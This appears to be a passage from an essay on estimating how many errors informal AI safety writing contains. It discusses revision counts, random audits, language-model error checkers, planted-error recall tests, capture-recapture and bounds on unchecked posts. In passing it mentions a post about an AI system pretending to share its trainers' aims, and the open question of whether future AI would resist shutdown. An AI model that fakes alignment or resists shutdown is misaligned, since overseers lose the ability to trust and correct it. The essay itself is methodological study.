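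Other differences work in the opposite direction. Maier left out columns and editorials, the parts of a newspaper most like an argument about AI risk. His method also depends on asking people with first-hand knowledge. Someone in a news story knows their own age and what they told the reporter, but nobody knows first-hand whether a future AI system would resist being switched off. A writer also has more to lose by correcting an argument than a reporter has by correcting an address. Writers could therefore publicly correct less than 1.9% of their errors in conceptual claims, even if they correct a far higher share of their errors in dates and chip counts.

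The order of work does carry over to AI safety writing. Maier's team first established which stories were wrong, without telling the reporters, and only then looked for corrections.

### Ten famous posts and 990 others

Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts about AI risk. Ten are widely read, and their authors have publicly revised four of them. The authors of the other 990 have revised six. If every revision corrected a real error that undermined the post, an auditor could calculate:

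- a revision rate of 10 in 1,000, or 1%, for the whole forum
- a revision rate of 4 in 10, or 40%, for the famous posts
- a revision rate of 6 in 990, or 0.6%, for the obscure posts

The forum's error rate is at least 1% and probably much higher, because few people read the 990 posts closely.

The 40% is closer to an error rate for the ten famous posts, although critics may have missed some of their errors too. It is weak evidence about the rest. Obscure posts could be much more reliable if posts become famous by making surprising claims, or less reliable if careful authors attract more readers. The sample is also tiny. Even if the ten posts were a random selection from the forum, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 69%.

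The two groups could still have the same error rate. If 40% of the obscure posts were wrong, 396 would be flawed, and six revisions would mean that authors had publicly corrected 1.5% of the flawed posts. The newspapers in Maier's study corrected only a slightly larger share of their flawed articles.

### Weighting by the chance of a check

Survey researchers have a standard way of dealing with unequal attention. If a text had a 2% chance of receiving a careful check, an error found in it represents about 50 errors in texts like it, because for each one that somebody checked, another 49 went unchecked. Assume for simplicity that a careful check always finds the error and that the author always corrects it. Then

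estimated number of wrong posts = sum of 1/p over all revised posts

where p is the chance that somebody carefully checks the post. If each famous post had an 80% chance of a check, the four revisions represent 4/0.8 = 5 wrong posts. If each obscure post had a 2% chance, the six revisions represent 6/0.02 = 300. The estimate is 305 wrong posts, or an error rate of 30.5%.

Nearly all of this comes from six revisions and a guess about obscure posts:

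| Chance of a check for an obscure post | Estimated wrong posts | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 155 | 15.5% |
| 2% | 305 | 30.5% |
| 1% | 605 | 60.5% |

The estimate would still be uncertain even if the chance of a wrong post being revised were known exactly. If that chance is 2% for obscure posts, each additional revision of one adds 50 wrong posts to the estimate. With a count of only six, ordinary random variation gives an error rate between roughly 12% and 66%.

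An auditor could estimate the chance from the comments. If 20 of the 990 obscure posts had received a detailed critique, the chance would be about 2%. But the weighting assumes that those 20 were no more likely to be wrong than the other 970. Readers often write a long critique because a post already looks wrong to them. In the extreme case, they would have recognised all the bad posts at a glance and criticised only those and a few others. The six revisions would then cover every error in the obscure posts, and the estimate of 300 would be far too high.

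The method fails for posts that had no chance of being checked. Suppose 600 of the obscure posts never had a reader able to assess them. The 20 critiques were then spread over the other 390, each of which had about a 5.1% chance of receiving one, so the six revisions represent 117 wrong posts. Adding the five from the famous group gives 122 wrong posts among the 400 that could have been checked. The 600 add nothing to this estimate, however many are wrong, because none of them was revised. The forum's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 12.2%, if all 600 are sound, to 72.2%, if all are wrong.

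Even famous texts can contain unchecked claims. Thousands of people may read a report without any of them opening its spreadsheet, and a conceptual premise may go unexamined because everyone in the discussion accepts it. An error rate based on revisions therefore requires an estimate of how likely each kind of claim is to be checked, and the number of readers is a poor substitute for that estimate. Weighting cannot recover errors in claims that nobody examined, so somebody has to audit a sample that includes them.

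## Checking a sample of texts, by people and by language models

An audit checks a defined sample of texts, whether or not anyone has complained about them. The auditor picks the sample at random, so an ignored post is as likely to be checked carefully as a famous one. If the auditor picks 100 posts from a forum of 1,000, each post has a 10% chance of selection, and nobody has to estimate that chance from the comments. If 600 of the 1,000 posts never had a reader able to assess them, the sample will include about 60 of them.

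An auditor who found serious errors in 30 of the 100 posts would estimate an error rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%. The weighted count of revisions gave almost the same estimate for an invented forum of this size, but its interval was 12% to 66%, and it relied on an assumed probability that a post would be checked.

Auditors miss errors too, so the calculation still includes the detection probability. But that probability now depends on the auditor's method, which other people can test, rather than on which posts happened to attract critics.

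### What an audit needs

To produce an error rate, an audit needs four things:

- A list of the population. An auditor could download everything published on the EA Forum and LessWrong before a certain date, but would also need a rule for deciding which posts are about AI risk.
- A random sample. Someone who picks the posts that look interesting will tend to pick surprising claims, which are more likely to be wrong.
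- A written definition of error, fixed before anyone reads the sample. It should cover the unit of counting and the treatment of claims that nobody can settle.
- A second judge, who rules on the same claims without seeing the first judge's verdicts. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of the error rate comes from one person's strictness.

Once the judges have decided which posts are wrong, they can look for public corrections to those posts, as Maier did with newspapers. The share of flawed posts with a correction estimates the product of the detection and recording probabilities. An auditor needs this product to convert a revision rate into an error rate.

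Few existing audits meet all four conditions. The blogger Elizabeth van Nostrand, for example, does "epistemic spot checks" on nonfiction books, in which she checks some of a book's claims to help her decide how far to trust the rest. This is a sensible way to judge one book, but it gives an error rate only if the claims she selects are typical of the others.

### Paying people to find errors

Elson, Hussey and colleagues write in *ERЯOR* that most errors in science are found by coincidence and that researchers are rarely rewarded for looking for them. Their programme tries to change this by paying for the search. The University of Bern's *ERROR* compares the programme to the technology industry's bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who find faults in their software.

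Reviewers look for incorrect or misinterpreted data, code, statistical analyses and citations, according to The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific errors* (2024). They can earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on the scale of the errors. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for preparing files and answering questions. They get another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones, as the programme's co-founder Malte Elson explained in an article excerpted on Slashdot.

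ERROR started in 2024 with highly cited psychology papers and aimed to check 100 papers in four years. In its first completed review, Russ Poldrack, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel. Wessel then estimated in a simulation study that his dataset had a 96% chance of still containing at least one undiscovered error after this paid review, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*.

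The programme is a good way to find mistakes in influential work, but its results can't give an error rate for psychology as a whole. Highly cited papers are not a random sample, and authors must agree to take part, as The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* notes. Authors who are confident in their work probably agree more readily. If 40% of papers had a serious error, and authors agreed to a review for 60% of sound papers but only 30% of flawed ones, 25% of the reviewed papers would be flawed.

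An auditor doesn't need permission to check a public forum post, which avoids most of this problem. Checking an unpublished spreadsheet behind the post would still require the author's help.

### Mathematics problems that experts had already reviewed

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, recently checked all of FrontierMath, its set of difficult, original mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Checking the whole set avoids sampling error. Each problem has an answer that a program can check automatically, so it is unusually clear what counts as an error: a wrong answer key, a faulty checking program, or a fatally ambiguous question.

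Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in the FrontierMath benchmark before its release. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later put the error rate at release at 7% and used 10% as a cautious estimate.

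These estimates were far too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch thought most of the flags were valid. Human review followed, and Epoch released a new version in June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and another 12 as removed, which together make up 42% of the set. The share was 43% for the three easier tiers and 38% for the hardest.

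Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. AI systems scored higher on the corrected problems, but their ranking stayed similar. The errors therefore affected estimates of how good the best system was much more than comparisons between systems.

The earlier check may have found so few errors because its reviewers missed most of them. If the true error rate was already 42% in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. The design was sound, with a random sample and a second reviewer, but random sampling only makes the checked problems typical of the rest. It doesn't help a reviewer notice errors in them. The results may also differ because Epoch added problems after 2024 or because the two reviews defined errors differently.

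The problems had definite answers, and the reviewers were experts in the subject. Claims about how future AI systems will behave are much harder to check, so a human audit of AI safety writing that finds few errors could easily have missed most of them.

### A language model reads 2,500 papers

Human audits are also expensive. ERROR's budget of 250,000 francs comes to 2,500 francs for each planned paper. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker that costs less than 50 cents a paper and ran it on 2,500 published papers about AI. It works as follows:

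- GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, failed calculations and contradictions between the text and a table.
- GPT-5 then checks each item again and removes those that look like false alarms. It also marks mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious.
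- A smaller model sorts the mistakes by type.
- GPT-5 suggests a correction where it can make one safely.

The instructions tell the model to ignore writing quality, novelty and the choice of experiments. Bianchi and colleagues drew the papers at random from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR, with equal numbers from each year. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper.

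| Venue | Flags per paper, first year | Flags per paper, 2025 | Average over all years | Papers with a potentially substantive flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 4.68 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 4.49 | 23.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 5.28 | 36.0% |

The increase at NeurIPS could have come from longer appendices, because the conference changed its rules on where authors put them. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages of each paper and still found an increase.

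Nearly all the papers (99.2%) had at least one flag. That figure is almost useless as an estimate of P(not A), because most flags concerned minor mistakes, such as giving the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. The share of papers with a potentially substantive flag is more relevant, but some of those papers' conclusions may still hold. One mistake counted as substantive was describing a dataset as 100 times larger than it was, which would mislead a reader but need not affect the result.

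Some of the mistakes overturned results. One theorem implied that a method for summarising networks would always give different networks different summaries. A human reviewer confirmed the flagged mistake by constructing two different networks with the same summary. In another paper, a single mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

Bianchi and colleagues measured the checker's precision, the share of its flags that are real errors, by dividing 60 papers among themselves and examining all 316 flags in them. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Many of the false alarms came from unusual notation or from faults in converting the PDF to text. In one case the conversion lost a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula as wrong.

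All 60 papers came from the minority with at least one potentially substantive flag. Precision could be different, and probably lower, in papers where the checker found only small problems.

The human reviewers and the checker also differed on severity. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the reviewers rated 86 as substantive and the checker rated 76, but only 62 received that rating from both. For this reason, Bianchi and colleagues advise caution with the exact counts.

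### From flags to errors

The number of flags differs from the number of errors in two ways. Some flags are false alarms, and some errors get no flag. Recall is the share of real errors that a checker flags. Multiplying flags by precision gives the number of real errors the checker found, and multiplying the total number of real errors by recall gives the same number. Therefore

true errors ≈ flags × precision / recall

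Suppose a checker raises 200 flags in a sample of posts, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5. It found 160 real errors, which were half of the total, so the sample contains about 320. With a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8, the sample would contain about 125. The number of flags equals the number of errors only when precision and recall are equal.

Precision is fairly easy to measure, since people can examine a sample of the flags. Recall is much harder, because it depends on errors that the checker missed. Its effect on the estimate is large:

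| Recall | Estimated errors from 200 flags with a precision of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 229 |
| 0.5 | 320 |
| 0.3 | 533 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |

In *To Err Is Human*, recall was 60% in a test with 90 planted errors. Applying the correction to the average of 4.66 flags gives

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper

Sampling error in the recall figure alone widens this to a range of about 5.5 to 7.8. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 90 errors were in copies of only five papers and may have been easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

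A checker's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common false claims are, so an auditor can't measure it on one body of writing and apply it to another. Consider a checker that flags 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, it raises 60 correct flags and 9 false alarms, a precision of 87%. If only 10 of the 1,000 are false, it raises about 6 correct flags and 10 false alarms, a precision of 38%. Anyone auditing forum posts should therefore have people check a random sample of the flags from those posts.

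### Tools for forum posts

In a 2025 article in The Signpost, the Wikipedia community's newspaper, an editor described asking ChatGPT to find errors in each day's featured article. The editor checked every alleged error, often after reading up on the subject, and fixed most of the ones they could confirm, in their own words. They considered a few of the fixes nitpicky but the vast majority important. Wikipedia had already chosen the articles, so neither complaints nor the editor's own interests affected which ones were checked.

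OpenErrata, a browser extension released in February 2026, checks posts on LessWrong and other sites. A reader with an OpenAI account can have a language model investigate a post, and the extension underlines the claims that the model judges incorrect. Other users see the underlining when they open the post. The model reads the whole text at once, without first splitting it into claims. The extension's developer, the LessWrong user lc, was surprised by how many of the articles he read seemed to have at least one or two errors, even with cautious instructions to the model.

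lc was describing the articles he happened to read, and he gave neither a count nor a measured precision, so his impression isn't an error rate. A low rate of false alarms would be enough to produce the same impression. If a post contains 100 true claims and the tool has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the post has a 63% chance of getting at least one false flag.

One commenter under the announcement objected strongly that the flags were often false or trivial. A post about inheriting property in Japan was apparently flagged for lacking a qualification that its next sentence supplied. In an earlier trial, lc asked another author whether a correction was accurate, and the author said it wasn't. The commenter also accused lc of choosing favourable examples by leaving out results from before the first release. lc answered that the examples were the first few after the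 release, and that the earlier results had been right just as often.

Other users described more faults. The extension flagged "almost one year" for a gap of about eight months, which a reader called borderline pedantry. It flagged "earlier this month" because it had the wrong publication date for the post. It also flagged a claim about the share of cases in which an AI system pretended to share its trainers' aims. The post's author thought the model had made this mistake because it couldn't see the graph just below the passage. This problem is especially relevant to AI safety posts, which often rely on graphs.

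The commenter was right that a tool's precision should be measured before it publishes corrections. But a handful of flags, good or bad, is too few to establish that precision. lc offered public access to the results, including a way to inspect a random sample, which could settle the question, but nobody seems to have published statistics from them. The extension had only 19 users when its store page was last updated in March 2026, according to ZeroPath's *OpenErrata*, so the set of results may still be small.

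RoastMyPost is a website that runs several checks on a blog post. Ozzie, who announced it on the EA Forum, called its false positive rate "significant". He recommended the site for drawing a person's attention to possible problems but warned against treating its results as publicly authoritative.

His users reported similar trouble. One said the site had flagged his main thesis as false and cited the arguments he was writing against as proof. Another clicked through a number of flags and found almost none that called for a change. Ozzie looked at that post and agreed that some of the flags were wrong. In one, the fact checker seemed to have confused the number of animals killed with the number alive at any one time. He also pointed out that the checker had confirmed most of the claims it investigated.

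That defence is reasonable if the aim is to reassure an author, but someone estimating an error rate needs to know what share of the flags were right.

### When the judges disagree

Checking flags by hand assumes that people can recognize errors. In *To Err Is Human*, the reviewers could often determine whether a flag was right with a calculation or a counterexample. Claims in ordinary prose are less clear-cut. *@Grok Is This True?* studied people asking chatbots to fact-check posts on the social network X, and compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time.

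The chatbots Grok and Perplexity did worse, matching the human fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% and 57.7% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers ran through its API came close enough to the humans that the difference could have been chance. Across a much larger set of posts, the two chatbots agreed with each other in 52.6% of cases and directly contradicted each other, with one calling a claim true and the other calling it false, in only 13.6%.

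The posts were mainly about politics, economics and current events, and people tend to request checks on claims that are already in dispute. Judges would probably agree more often about the chip counts and dates in a random sample of AI safety posts, but they might agree even less often about the conceptual claims.

Disagreement of this size has a large effect on an estimate. Suppose two judges examine 100 flags. The first confirms 80 and the second confirms 68, including 56 that the first also confirms. Both reject 8, so they agree on 64% of the flags. Precision is 56% if both judges must confirm a flag, and 92% if one confirmation is enough. With 200 flags and a recall of 0.5, the estimated number of errors could be anywhere from 224 to 368.

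A third judge could decide the disputed flags to produce a single number. But the auditor should still report the range, since another panel might have decided those flags differently. If most of the disputes come from one part of the definition, such as whether "almost one year" can mean eight months, it is better to rewrite the definition and have the judges start again.

### What the tools leave unchecked

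These tools mostly check facts, sums and citations, and their coverage of those is limited. RoastMyPost's link checker tests whether a cited page exists, but not whether it supports the claim. Its mathematics checker mainly handles simple arithmetic. OpenErrata is designed to skip disputed claims, which makes sense for a tool that corrects people's writing in public.

Checking whether an argument's steps support its conclusion is harder. RoastMyPost has a fallacy checker, but Ozzie considers it too aggressive, partly because it gets too little context. The checker in *To Err Is Human* found broken proofs, but proofs are easier to check because they state their assumptions and steps in precise notation, and one counterexample can refute a theorem. An argument about AI risk usually leaves some of its assumptions unstated, so a model has to guess what the author meant before it can judge whether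 the conclusion follows.

A tool could have found one error in the AI 2027 timelines forecast, the misplaced data point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by comparing the graph with METR's published figure. It would have had much more trouble finding the speedup bug, which was in the code. A rule that excludes disputed claims would have left out the choice between exponential and superexponential growth, although that choice strongly affected the forecast.

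An auditor who uses these tools should therefore report two results. The first is an error rate for facts, sums and citations, based on machine flags that people have checked. The second is the share of arguments with a faulty step, which for now requires people to mark the claims each conclusion depends on and judge the inferences between them. A low error rate is only weak evidence that few arguments are faulty. If seven of the 12 claims that the invented post's conclusion depends on were inferences or conceptual claims, a tool that caught every factual error would still leave most of the 12 unchecked.

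## Estimating the errors nobody found

Researchers can estimate a checker's recall, the share of real errors it finds, without a full list of the errors in a text. They either plant a known number of errors or have two checkers read the same text independently and measure how much their findings overlap.

### Planting errors

A researcher adds errors to copies of some texts and gives the copies to a checker that doesn't know where the errors are. If it finds 30 of 50 planted errors, its recall is about 60%. If it also finds 90 real errors in the same texts, they probably contain about 150 real errors in total. The calculation is

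estimated real errors = real errors found × errors planted / planted errors found

Using planted errors to estimate how many real errors a checker missed works only if the planted errors are as easy to find as the real ones. If the texts contain 300 real errors and the checker finds 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, it finds 90 real errors. Dividing 90 by 60% gives an estimate of 150, half the true number.

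In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. The errors came from a list of 62 categories, ranging from wrong statistics to unjustified causal claims. Litvak then gave the altered papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Together, the systems found 93, because they missed different errors.

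Litvak did not measure false positives, so a tool that flagged every sentence would do well on a test like this. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments were probably right, since the papers had faults of their own, but nobody checked them.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had deleted one paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure and exclusion. A careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had run many analyses and reported only the favourable ones, but no system flagged this possibility. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a test in which language models did badly at identifying passages removed from a document, even though they were given the original.

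### Why the recall figures differ

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and pure mathematics. Their best system found 71.6% of the errors, almost the same share as Litvak's. It did best on flawed experiments (85.2%) and false claims (83.3%), and worst on small changes to formulas and numbers (47.3%). Language models wrote and screened the planted errors, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that these may be the kind that language models detect.

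Another test gave a much lower figure. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models identify the main claims of machine learning papers and rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. To remove easy errors, they gave each altered paper to a fresh copy of the model that had planted the error, and kept the error only if the copy missed it. Only about 5% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote passed the full selection process. GPT-5 did best on the final set of 713 errors, one per paper. It found 39.1% when it could name ten suspect passages per paper, and 9% when it could name one.

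The 39.1% is low partly because Xi and colleagues had removed the errors that models found easily. Litvak had also thrown out a first set of errors that language models found too easily. Both wanted a test hard enough to separate good systems from bad ones, so the recall figures partly reflect how difficult the researchers made the errors. They can't be applied directly to mistakes that authors make by accident.

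Testing on errors that authors have already admitted avoids this problem. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* tested models on 245 papers withdrawn from arXiv, using each author's explanation as the answer key. Each model could list up to five critical problems per paper. The best model, OpenAI's o3, identified the author's error in 48.2% of the papers when given PDFs and 50.6% when given the source files.

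Even these figures depend on the judge. Two language models compared each answer with the author's explanation, and an answer counted only if both accepted it. o3's recall on the PDFs would have been 80.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge and 50.2% with o3 as the only judge. Gemini sometimes accepted a match by guessing which equation the author had meant.

| Test | Errors | Best system's recall |
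|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 planted in psychology papers | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted in papers from eight fields | 71.6% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted in machine learning papers, easy ones removed | 39.1% |
| Withdrawn arXiv papers | 245 that authors had admitted | 48.2% to 50.6% |

The models in the last two tests date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But the withdrawn papers may make recall look too high, because somebody had already found each error in that test, and errors that nobody has found are likely to be harder to detect. The researchers also left out errors that a reader could not have detected from the paper alone.

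Recall varies so much between types of error that an auditor should estimate the number of each type separately. Litvak suggests dividing the number of errors found of each type by that type's recall, but points out that this fails for any type that no system finds.

### Two readers and their overlap

The second method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them, and later catches another batch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen used this reasoning for fish in 1896 and Lincoln developed it independently for waterfowl in 1930.

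Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, applied it to misprints. Two people read the same proofs independently. The proofs contain N misprints, a number nobody knows. The first reader notices any given misprint with probability p and the second with probability q. On average, then

- the first reader finds n1 = N × p
- the second reader finds n2 = N × q
- both find the same m = N × p × q

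Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes p and q:

n1 × n2 / m = (N × p × N × q) / (N × p × q) = N

If one reader finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The second reader found half of the first reader's errors, so the second reader's 10 are probably half of the total. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, which leaves about four that neither noticed.

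The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With five shared errors instead of six it would be 24, and with seven it would be about 17. If the readers share none, the formula divides by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend a version by Chapman that corrects for small samples:

N ≈ (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

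For the same two readers this gives about 19, with a rough 95% interval from 16, the number they have already found, to 25.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several inspectors read a design document or code separately, and the team compares the defects they find to estimate how many remain. If the estimate suggests that many do, the team can inspect the work again. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a review that found inspections catch 57% of defects on average.

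### When both readers find the easy errors

The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. If the text with an estimated 20 errors also contained 20 subtle ones that neither reader could have noticed, one reader would still find 12 errors and the other 10, with 6 in common. The estimate would still be 20, although the true number would be 40.

A less extreme mixture of easy and hard errors also makes the estimate too low. Both readers find most of the easy errors, so their lists overlap heavily and they appear to have found nearly everything. If each error is equally hard for both readers, but some errors are harder than others, the estimate is roughly

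N / (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the detection probabilities divided by their mean. If c is 0, all errors are equally findable and the estimate is right on average. If c is 1, the estimate is about half the true number.

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated this with two inspectors and 30 defects. In one case, 20 defects were hard and 10 were easy, and each inspector had an 8% chance of finding a hard defect and a 72% chance of finding an easy one. The median estimate of the total was 13. The inspectors would have found about 12 between them, so they would have concluded that one was left when there were about 18. When all 30 defects were easy, the median estimate was 29.

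In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested the method on inspections of real software requirements documents and also found that the estimates tended to be too low. They recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

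The method also requires the readers to work independently. If one has seen the other's list, or both have read the same critical comment under a post, their lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will again be too low. But if one reader mainly checks figures and the other mainly checks logic, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate can be far too high.

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of human reviewers with AI systems suggests that this could happen in practice. People wrote 39% of the comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty. On average, people and AI systems both commented on about seven paragraphs per paper, while people alone commented on nine others and AI systems alone on about 15. The comments were not confirmed errors, but an auditor who paired one person with one model could expect a small overlap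 for the same reason.

Finally, the readers have to agree on what an error is. If each of the two readers in the earlier example also raises four false alarms, and none are the same, the estimate rises from 20 to 16 × 14 / 6, or about 37. A judge should therefore remove false alarms before anyone calculates the overlap. The judge must also recognise when two readers have described the same flaw in different words. If the judge spots only four of the six matches, the estimate rises from 20 to 30.

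### Running the same model twice

The developer of OpenErrata, the browser extension that checks posts with a language model, noticed that when he deleted its results and ran it again, it often found different errors that were also valid. Two runs could provide the lists for a capture-recapture estimate. If the first run finds five confirmed errors in a post, the second finds four, and two are the same, the estimated total is ten errors.

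Litvak ran each language model three times on the same papers, and the repeats did not turn up additional planted errors. If a model finds the same 71 errors in two runs, the estimated total is 71 × 71 / 71 = 71, which implies that the model missed nothing, when it actually missed 29.

The tests by Xi and colleagues give some support to the developer's observation. GPT-5 wrote part of the test itself, and the selection kept only the errors in that part that it had missed. Yet when GPT-5 took the final test, it found 30.9% of these errors. Some of that improvement could have come from more lenient scoring or from reading PDFs instead of source files.

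Whether reruns help probably depends on the model, the instructions and the type of text. But even if two runs find different errors, they share the same model's blind spots. The ten errors in the example are best understood as the number the tool would find over many runs. This figure is useful because it shows how much a single run misses, but the post could contain many more errors that the tool would never find.

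### Arguments with something missing

An argument about AI risk can fail even if every sentence in it is true. The author may have left out a consideration that would change the conclusion, or divided the problem into the wrong parts. For example, a forecast might multiply the probabilities of five stages that lead to a catastrophe. If a catastrophe could also happen without the third stage, the product is too low. A checker looking for false sentences would miss this error, because the forecast leaves the other route out.

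Such mistakes resemble the omissions that none of Litvak's systems detected. Experts can miss them too, as they missed the gap in the RHIC collider's safety argument.

Readers who share an assumption will usually miss a post's failure to defend it. For example, if every reader takes it for granted that training produces an AI system with a single fixed goal, they are unlikely to list the missing defense of that premise as an error. Adding more readers with the same view will not change the estimate, and close agreement between their lists could even make the post look thoroughly checked.

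An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing readers who disagree about AI risk or come from different fields. An economist might notice that a forecast of rapid automation leaves out the time companies take to reorganise, while an engineer might notice a missing limit on computer hardware. But their different expertise would also make their lists overlap less, which pushes the estimate up. The auditor has no reason to expect this increase to cancel the effect of the omissions that all the readers miss.

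People will also disagree about which omissions are errors, because an author may have considered a point and judged it too unimportant to mention. One possible rule is to count an omission only if the missing point would at least double or halve the author's stated odds for the conclusion. Many posts give no odds, so judges would sometimes have to decide instead whether the conclusion would still hold.

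### A study of 60 forum posts

A small team could try both methods on a set of forum arguments. It might work as follows:

- The team randomly selects 60 recent posts that argue for a conclusion about AI risk, and saves a copy of each. Recent posts are less likely to be in the models' training data, which could help a model recognise an altered passage.
- Two people mark the claims on which each post's conclusion depends, before anyone looks for errors.
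- Someone who will not do any checking plants two errors in each copy. Of the 120 planted errors, 30 are wrong facts, 30 are faulty calculations, 30 are invalid inferences, and 30 are omissions made by deleting a premise or qualification that the argument needs.
- Four checkers read all the copies independently. Two are people, one of them from outside the AI safety community, and two are language models from different companies. None may look up the original post or its comments.
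- Judges decide which flags are real errors and which flags describe the same error, without knowing who raised them.

If each post takes three hours, the two human checkers need 360 hours between them, and the judges need more. This is a lot of work, but manageable. The team should keep the altered copies private, or readers might mistake them for the originals.

The team would first try capture-recapture on the planted errors, where it knows the right answer. If the overlap between checkers suggests that there are 18 invalid inferences among the planted errors when there are really 30, the method is probably giving estimates that are too low for the real ones as well. Then the team would use the share of planted errors found to estimate the number of real errors of each type. The results might look like this:

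| Type of error | Planted errors found | Real errors found | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | 24 of 30 | 90 | about 112 |
| Faulty calculations | 20 of 30 | 16 | 24 |
| Invalid inferences | 10 of 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Omissions | 0 of 30 | 3 | no estimate |

In these invented results, the checkers find more than four times as many wrong facts as invalid inferences, but correcting for recall reduces the ratio to less than two. The corrected figures are still uncertain. The checkers find 10 of the 30 planted invalid inferences, which gives a 95% interval for recall of about 19% to 51%, so the number of real invalid inferences could be from about 39 to 104.

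The team could also test its checkers on accidental errors. It would take older posts whose authors later admitted a mistake, restore the original text, and see how often the checkers found the mistake. These errors are more natural than planted ones, but somebody has already found them.

Omissions are the hardest errors to estimate. If the checkers find none of the 30 that the team planted, their recall for omissions of that kind is probably below 10%. The three real omissions they did find could then be out of a total of 30, 300 or more. Planting more omissions would narrow the range for recall, but the team can only delete points that somebody has already thought of. The real posts may also lack considerations that nobody on the team has thought of.

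## What can be calculated from an incomplete record

Most informal AI safety writing will stay unchecked even if several teams run studies like the one of 60 posts. Suppose a forum has 1,000 arguments about AI risk. People have checked 100 of them closely, and in 30 they found an error that changes the conclusion. The error rate among the checked arguments is 30%, but the rate for the whole forum also depends on the other 900, which nobody has examined.

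### Bounds on the error rate

The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains how to calculate the range of answers that incomplete data allow before anyone makes an assumption about the missing part. Economists call this partial identification. For the forum, the calculation starts from

error rate = (share checked × error rate among checked) + (share unchecked × error rate among unchecked)

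The only unknown is the error rate among the 900 unchecked arguments. If all of them are sound, 30 of the 1,000 arguments are wrong, or 3%. If all 900 are wrong, the total is 930, or 93%. The range is 90 percentage points wide because 90% of the arguments are unchecked.

A bigger forum would not narrow the range. With 10,000 arguments, 1,000 checks and 300 errors, it is still 3% to 93%. Manski separates this kind of uncertainty from sampling error, which shrinks as a sample grows. Knowing how many errors the checkers miss doesn't narrow the range either. If a test with planted errors showed that checkers find 60% of them, the 100 arguments checked in the smaller forum would contain about 50 errors, and the range would move to between 5% and 95%.

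*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) applies the same method to early coronavirus testing. In the three places it discusses, so few people had been tested that the possible range for the infection rate was more than 98 percentage points wide. But people usually needed symptoms or contact with an infected person to get a test, so it was reasonable to assume that untested people were less likely to be infected than tested people. Under that assumption, the rate for the whole population can be no higher than the rate among those tested.

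Similar assumptions about the unchecked arguments give these results for the forum:

| Assumption about the 900 unchecked arguments | Error rate for the forum |
|---|---|
| None | 3% to 93% |
| No more likely to be wrong than the checked ones | 3% to 30% |
| Half as likely to be wrong | 16.5% |
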